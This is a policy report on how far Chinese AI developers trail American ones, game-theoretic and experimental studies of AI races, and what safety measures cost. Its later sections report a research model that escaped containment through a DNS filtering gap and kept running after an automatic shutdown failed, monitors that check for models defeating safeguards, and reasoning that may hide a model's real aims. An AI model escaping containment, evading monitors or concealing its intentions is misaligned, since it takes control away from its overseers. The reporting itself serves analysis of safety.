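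Copying a method is easier than discovering it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works helps, since a rival can then put all its effort into it. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

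Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, but the benefit to followers is limited because researchers also move towards the leaders. According to Epoch, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

Epoch thinks distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers the most. It needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to frontier ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

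Stealing a model's weights would be far quicker than any of these. The thief would have the whole model at once and could run it as far as its own compute allowed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a state can steal weights or research secrets, and writes that frontier developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state. A follower that stole one model would still need compute and skilled people to build the next one.

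The compute needed to reach a fixed capability also falls over time. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell nearly threefold a year, and perhaps faster, since DeepSeek-V3 was better.

A rough calculation shows how much of the lag compute alone could explain. Suppose the follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year, and both sides' compute grows by a factor g. If the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does, its lag in years is

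ln k / ln(f × g)

If k is 10, f is 2.9 and g is 2.5 (the recent growth in AI compute worldwide), the lag is about 14 months, twice the measured average of seven. If distillation made the follower's compute three times as effective, k would fall to about 3.3 and the lag to about seven months. This close match with the measured average is partly luck, because every input is uncertain. But Chinese developers have done better than expected from their compute, and help from the leader is one plausible reason.

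### How much of the follower's speed depends on the leader

If much of a follower's progress depends on the leader, a leader that slows down also slows the follower. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point by dividing Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models as research tools. The gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American developers slowed down.

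In an example with invented numbers, the leader is 12 months from a dangerous capability and the follower is seven months behind the leader. If the leader stops, a fully independent follower reaches the capability in 19 months, so stopping delays it by seven months. A follower that would slow to half speed once it had no leader to learn from still reaches the leader's present level in seven months, because it can copy models already on sale. It then needs 24 months to make the remaining 12 months of progress, so it reaches the capability after 31 months, a delay of 19 months. The follower may use as much compute as before but make less progress with it, so counting chips would overstate substitution.

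There is good evidence that Chinese developers use American models heavily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies held at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These figures come from Anthropic, the alleged victim, and nobody outside the company has verified them. SCSP also cautions that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation.

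How much the copying helped is harder to establish. Fedasiuk reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and disabled it for more than two weeks of that time under the June export order. Copying Fable 5 could have improved the last stage of K3's training but could hardly have produced the underlying model, though earlier Claude models were available for much longer.

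*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting off distillation would not hamper Chinese developers much. Distilled data mainly gives a model a start in reasoning. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason this way without any distilled examples. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write training data, as American developers pay theirs. Zyphra distils models too, so the author is not neutral, but the R1 result is strong evidence that followers have a substitute. It is slower and needs more compute, which Chinese developers are short of. Fedasiuk, on the other side of the policy debate, similarly concludes that stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

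One test of this is what happens as American developers tighten their defences. They already restrict access by location and identity, and Anthropic publicly accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models in February 2026. The largest campaign it has reported, 28.8 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba, ran from April 22 to June 5. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese developers were using American output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The defences have evidently not cut followers off, so the arrival of K3.1 Pro since then does not show that Chinese developers can do without American models. Their persistence suggests that they find distillation worth considerable effort.

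K3.1 Pro is also some evidence of independence. Moonshot says it received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, and Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models have the same base. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that depends least on distilled data, although a developer can still use a stronger American model to grade its own model's attempts.

But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why. American developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so there may be fewer examples of hacking to copy. If so, followers lag most in the areas where leaders restrict what their models will do.

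The evidence suggests that Chinese developers depend partly on American frontier models. If American frontier development stopped, they would keep improving their own models, but probably more slowly once they had learned what they could from the existing American ones. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the slowdown would be. A leader that wanted followers to take longer to catch up could keep its strongest models to itself or limit them to selected customers, but it would lose sales.

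### Reaching the frontier first, or a few months later

Some dangers depend on who first reaches a given level of AI capability, or on when anyone reaches it. An AI system that its developer cannot control is dangerous as soon as it exists, whoever built it. The first country to find thousands of software flaws with AI can exploit them before others repair them, and a developer whose models speed up its own research may be able to widen its lead. A seven-month lag matters a great deal for these dangers, because the decisive events may happen before the follower catches up.

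Other dangers arise once enough people have a capability, even if better models exist elsewhere. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking when it completed a simulated attack on a company network. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack, but criminals can choose badly defended targets.

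For this kind of misuse, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. A closed model reaches the capability first, so its developer can monitor how people use it, and software companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their software before an open model catches up. The follower can also limit the capability before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did when it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks.

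A follower can also win customers without reaching the leader's level. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and was the most-used model there in early October. If American companies paused development but kept selling their existing products, cheaper Chinese models could continue to win business.

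An American slowdown directly delays the capabilities that American developers would have reached first. It delays the release of a dangerous open-weight Chinese model only to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American ones.

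## How competition changes what developers spend on safety, in theory and experiment

A leading developer risks more by spending time on safety the closer its rivals are behind it. If it spends three months testing a model, it alone gives up the time, compute, money or performance that this takes. If the tests prevent a disaster that would have hurt everyone, its rivals benefit as much as it does, and they have also gained three months on it.

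Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers are each worth $100 billion. A safety test costs a developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three by one percentage point. The test is worth $1 billion to each developer, or $3 billion altogether, so a developer that runs it alone loses $1 billion. If all three run it on their own models, each pays $2 billion and gets $3 billion in benefits. Each would therefore accept a rule requiring all three to run the test, even though none would run it alone.

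The loss from acting alone can be larger than this, because some of the lost sales go to competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Governments can face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. The size of the effect depends on how many rivals there are, how close they are, and how much they mind losing.

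### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

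A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, the least skilled team can tie with the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the most skilled team takes every precaution. At µ = 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

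Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. One team then considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI succeeds with probability s either way and the team gains e if the AI is its own. The expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
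- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner, so it loses less by making its own AI dangerous.

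If every team instead knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At half that enmity, it can maintain 0.6.

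These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for several cases:

| Teams, enmity, µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

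Less enmity and a larger role for skill always lower the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The most surprising result is that the race in this model is safest under complete ignorance, when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other numbers in the model, as the third and fifth rows show. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can compare their rivals' released models on dozens of benchmarks. Hiding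 capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The model leaves out a great deal. For example, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot pause, watch its rivals and start again. But the model gives a reason to think that a close Chinese follower could make American developers less careful, particularly if they fear a Chinese victory more than one by another American company.

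### When a worse disaster does not slow anyone down

It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible risk would make everyone stop. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why it might not. Two players race to deploy an AI system worth V to whoever is first. Deploying costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and an unsafe system costs both players D. The expected payoffs, if the winner takes everything, are:

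- first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second player: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so the advantage of being first is πV − I, however large D is. With V = 100, π = 50%, I = 10 and D = 200, the first player expects −60 and the second −100. If D rises to 1,000, they expect −460 and −500. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the system, but going first is still better than going second by 40.

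A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 60% and the rival's with probability 50%, the advantage of going first grows by a tenth of D, plus 10 for its better chance of getting the prize. The worse the disaster would be, the more reason this developer has to hurry. Tan sees this pattern in the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified joining the race by saying that others would be less careful.

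These results all depend on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system whatever the first player does, which the futility objection also assumes. If waiting instead gives a 50% chance that the rival also waits and nobody deploys anything, a player in the first example expects −50 from waiting and −60 from deploying. With D at 1,000, the player expects −250 from waiting and −460 from deploying, so a worse disaster now gives a stronger reason to wait.

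Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches this more hopeful result when players choose before the race starts, but argues that the AI race has already begun. Even so, a race can slow down after it starts if the players respond to each other.

Sharing the prize would also help. In the first example, going first would bring no advantage if the second player received 40% of the prize.

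### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it wants to win customers from its rivals or because it ignores the danger it creates for others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

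At full speed, each developer uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research, so each developer's research pace doubles every year.

The danger comes from having a powerful model in use and from each jump to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and both kinds of danger are proportional to e^(−S). A year of safety work at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that slows down spends more months exposed to danger, but knows more about safety when it reaches each new level.

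For a developer that puts x% of its compute into capability research, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50 this gives 18 months. If the developer halves its research share to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and the time to arrival is 12 × log₂(3.586) = 22.1 months. Halving the share delays arrival by only about four months because the slower developer reaches the later stages with more chips, so a long delay requires very deep cuts.

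Gan then puts three such developers in competition. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are tied.

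A month's delay lowers a racing developer's expected payoff by about 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. The delay reduces only the danger from that developer's own models, which is a third of the total. The developer will therefore accept it only if slowing all three developers by a month would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3%, three times its 2.75% loss. (The percentages are relative, so a 1% rise would take a 50% chance to 50.5%.) Under a common rule, no developer loses ground, and a rise of 0.25% is enough.

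Of the 8.3%, the contest accounts for 7.5 points, the danger that each developer ignores for 0.5, and the ordinary preference for earlier money for 0.25. This leads to very different outcomes:

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
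| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than a common rule because developers compete for a prize and because each ignores some of the danger its research creates. The contest's share of that gap depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each developer instead counted all the danger its research created but still competed, the risk would be 33%, and the contest would explain only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other, so either one alone leads to much slower development than the two together.

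The common rule in this model is close to a complete stop. All three developers are also in the same country and have no foreign rival. If a country took 69 months over work its developers could do in 18, a follower seven months behind would have plenty of time to overtake it. The row with a 12-month limit is more relevant to a country acting alone. That shorter delay still cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, although the calculation leaves out any danger from foreign developers.

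In an ideal case, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every developer released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its research added. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers slows down and the other two respond in their own interest:

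| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one slows down | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one developer's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule would, about what one would expect from a developer that produces a third of the danger. In the first row, the rivals also slow down a little. If they had carried on at 50%, the risk under Gan's formula would be about 61% instead of 57%, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer's own research.

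An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is still large, so if the model is even roughly right, the claim that one developer's restraint changes nothing is wrong. But that developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Few boards would accept that, so the developer might keep going even if it believed the risk figures.

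A voluntary agreement to slow down would have the same weakness, because each developer could gain by secretly speeding up again. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, which includes safety audits but no limit on speed.

Economists disagree about how rivals would respond if one developer held back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm credibly commits to caution, this should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to an account of the work by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

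In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small step depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each developer is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly three times that value. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which two firms can sometimes slow down together without a rule.

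These differences matter for unilateral restraint because a rival that speeds up could cancel some of the benefit. An enforceable common rule avoids this problem by fixing everyone's speed. That may explain why companies ask for regulation while they keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common limits because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### More developers in the race

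In all three models, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its AI unsafe. In Gan's, each new competitor is another rival from whom a developer can take the prize. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk.

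Gan assumes each new developer brings its own compute, so adding a developer also adds chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and the risk still rises because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Reality is probably between these two assumptions, because new developers raise money for new chips but also compete for the same limited supply.

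According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that if a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan makes a similar argument about shared disasters.

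The number of firms also affects whether limits on compute help. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk when there are many firms, but can lower it when there are few, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A compute cap could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few competitors if the developers met it by cutting safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an option that guards against this by combining a limit on research with a minimum for safety. Developers would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research.

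If a developer moves abroad, the number of competitors stays the same, but it would rise if a foreign government reacted to an American slowdown by funding a new national developer. In these models, the new developer would speed up foreign work and also put pressure on all the others to be less careful.

### Which results depend on the inputs

Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how quickly AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. The 18-month length of the race is therefore an assumption of the model, and only the comparison with slower paths is a result.

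The results respond to changes in the inputs in different ways:

- If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so the danger that developers ignore becomes the larger cause.
- Below a risk of about 12%, the developers would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median risks of 5–10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a fast takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous.
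- If the takeoff period at full speed lasts 36 months, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%.
- If safety research teaches developers nothing, slowing down only lengthens their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

The last case matters most for the argument about restraint. In Gan's model, each month is valuable because developers learn something that makes later systems safer. Tan similarly assumes that the chance of a safe system rises steadily as researchers spend more time on it. If the hard problems need experiments on more capable systems, developers might learn much less from a long pause at today's level than Gan and Tan assume.

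Racing developers also offset part of any gain in safety by speeding up. Suppose a rule makes all three spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%. They would feel safer going faster and would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The size of this effect is doubtful, since the developers in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period. They can move those chips to research without losing revenue, which a real company needs. Still, a rule that requires safety spending without limiting speed could achieve less than its drafters expect.

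### An experiment with paid participants

Real people may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether they do, using participants from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

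The two players in each pair acted as competing technology companies. In every round they chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

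A player could gain a lot by choosing the unsafe option just once. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, two players who always chose the safe option would each expect 59 points, and two who always chose the unsafe option would each expect about 27. A player who made one unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent would win the race with a setback risk of less than 7%, and would expect about 103 points.

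Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. In the 10% group, added later, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponents. If a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind multiplied those odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

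The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose the unsafe option is weak. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each participant's first move. In a simpler analysis the effect reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so. Players get ahead by making unsafe choices, so the leaders include many people who take risks anyway, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their position. The copying result is stronger, although it narrowly missed significance in the kind of analysis the researchers had registered in advance.

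The experiment also differs from the AI race in two important ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, not rivals or the public, and the prize was £2, whereas an AI company can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Because every participant had a competitor, the results also cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

Even so, if people copy a rival's carelessness, they may also copy its caution, which would give unilateral restraint a benefit beyond its direct effect. But participants in the experiment saw their opponent's choice after every round, whereas a developer can't see most of what its rivals do.

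### When unsafe work is slower

All these models assume that a developer can go faster by being less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score rises whenever it drops a precaution. Gan assumes a weaker trade-off, since half of the safety learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute. But unsafe work can also cause delays. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026 after its agents misbehaved, and a developer that had prevented those incidents could have kept working.

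Suppose skipping a safety measure saves a developer m months but raises the chance of a serious incident by p, and an incident would delay the developer by d months. Skipping it saves time on average only if m is greater than p × d. If skipping saves one month and an incident would cause a four-month delay, skipping is slower on average whenever it raises the chance of an incident by more than 25 percentage points. Even a developer that cared only about winning would still take every safety measure that saved time on average.

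Competition therefore shouldn't push safety to zero, and may encourage it in some areas. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams would have to be safe "at least in some regards" for their systems to work in the real world. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, but they have less reason to care whether a model could help a stranger attack someone else's network. Competition does least to encourage measures that protect outsiders or prevent a catastrophe so rare that most developers would finish the race without one.

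Safety and capability research also overlap. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, which would make it hard for a regulator to tell them apart. In one of its calculations, developers spend 25% of their compute on safety research, and this advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research would. Because of this overlap, a developer in a hurry gives up less capability progress by doing safety research, but a required safety budget would also slow the race less than it appears to.

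In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the idea that safer AI development has to be slower. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. Such measures cost developers little, so competition is not much of an obstacle to them, though it remains an obstacle to expensive measures such as holding back a finished model for months.

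Delay also deters carelessness only if the careless developer's rivals can keep going. If a government responded to one company's accident by stopping the whole industry, that company would lose time but would not fall behind its rivals. A penalty on the company at fault would give it a much stronger reason to be careful. Tan argues that legal liability could deter unsafe deployment in advance, but admits that nobody could enforce it after a disaster that destroyed everything. Courts and regulators would have to apply it to smaller failures, early enough for developers to expect the same treatment for larger ones.

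## What safety measures cost, and which ones survive competition

Real safety measures use different resources, although the race models represent safety as a single quantity that a developer can raise or lower. A filter takes a little compute for each customer question, a pause takes time, and strict security takes money and slows researchers down. Some measures take too little to give a rival much of an advantage, while others could use up a large part of a developer's lead.

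### Filters and monitors

Many developers run a filter, usually a smaller model, that reads users' questions and the main model's answers and blocks exchanges about, for example, making biological weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of its filters, called constitutional classifiers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But they added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer a question and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

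In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that adds about 1% to the compute and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. A detector that uses little compute first checks the main model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go to a filter that uses more. A company that spent $10 billion a year on answering questions would have paid about $2.4 billion for the first version and $100 million for the second.

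Monitoring a developer's own models adds more overhead. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began checking all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every word fragment, and automated investigators examine any apparent unauthorised access, data theft or attempt to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot tell within 30 minutes whether an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run models rather than adjust their parameters.

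Suppose, for a rough estimate of the delay, that monitored work takes up half of a developer's research compute. Monitoring then adds 10% to the total compute needed, so the same chips can do about 91% as much research. If quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, the pace falls to about 95% of what it was, and a year's progress takes about 18 days longer.

The monitors can also miss things. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

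### Removing a dangerous ability

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so a filter does little to protect it and the developer has to change the model itself. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the change cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

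The removal did not visibly hurt Moonshot's commercial position, since K3.1 Pro still ranked just behind the best American model. But it did not make the model safe. A model that scores 81% on a hacking test can still help an attacker, and a skilled group could train the downloaded model on the missing material. Removing more would presumably make the model less useful for defending computer networks, which takes many of the same skills as attacking them.

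### Pauses, a shelved model and testing time

OpenAI's two-week pause in August continued to delay research after it ended. The company had to check each type of research before letting it resume, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold when it announced the pause. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

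The second pause began after an incident on September 20, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

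OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one, so it lost compute as well as time. The pause ended on October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

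The two pauses add up to about 25 days. That is about a tenth of the lead over Chinese developers if the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, but more than a quarter if it is 93 days, the lag Raschka found for K3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough, because the August pause stopped only part of the company's training.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, and the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. As a result, OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra for a few weeks, an older model that K3.1 Pro had beaten on Artificial Analysis's index. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored on it.

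Ordinary testing before release also takes time, and competition seems to have shortened it. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* links those reports to a new version of the company's safety rules, which relies more on automated tests. Automation may explain part of the change, since a program can run overnight tests that once took a team weeks.

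But tests can miss problems that only show up in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. The existing tests had not caught the failures, so OpenAI suspended access to the model and wrote new tests.

Anthropic took longer to release its strongest model, Mythos. It gave a restricted group access in April 2026 and released a safer version more widely in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic manager, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two months is a long delay by current standards, though Anthropic could earn money from the restricted version in the meantime.

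### Security and safety research

RAND, an American think tank, grades the security of AI developers from level 1 to level 5. Level 4 should protect a model's weights from most attacks by states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, calls for roughly that level once AI can either replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons or automate AI research. Once AI can automate AI research, the security should also stop malicious insiders, and the controls should apply even to the chief executive.

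Security at this level requires spending on guards and software, and it also slows research, because researchers have to work in separate compartments, request access to models and work under monitoring. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says Level 5 may not be possible yet. The developer also gets only part of the benefit. If a Chinese company stole the weights of an American model, the developer might lose some customers, but much of the damage would fall on the United States as a whole.

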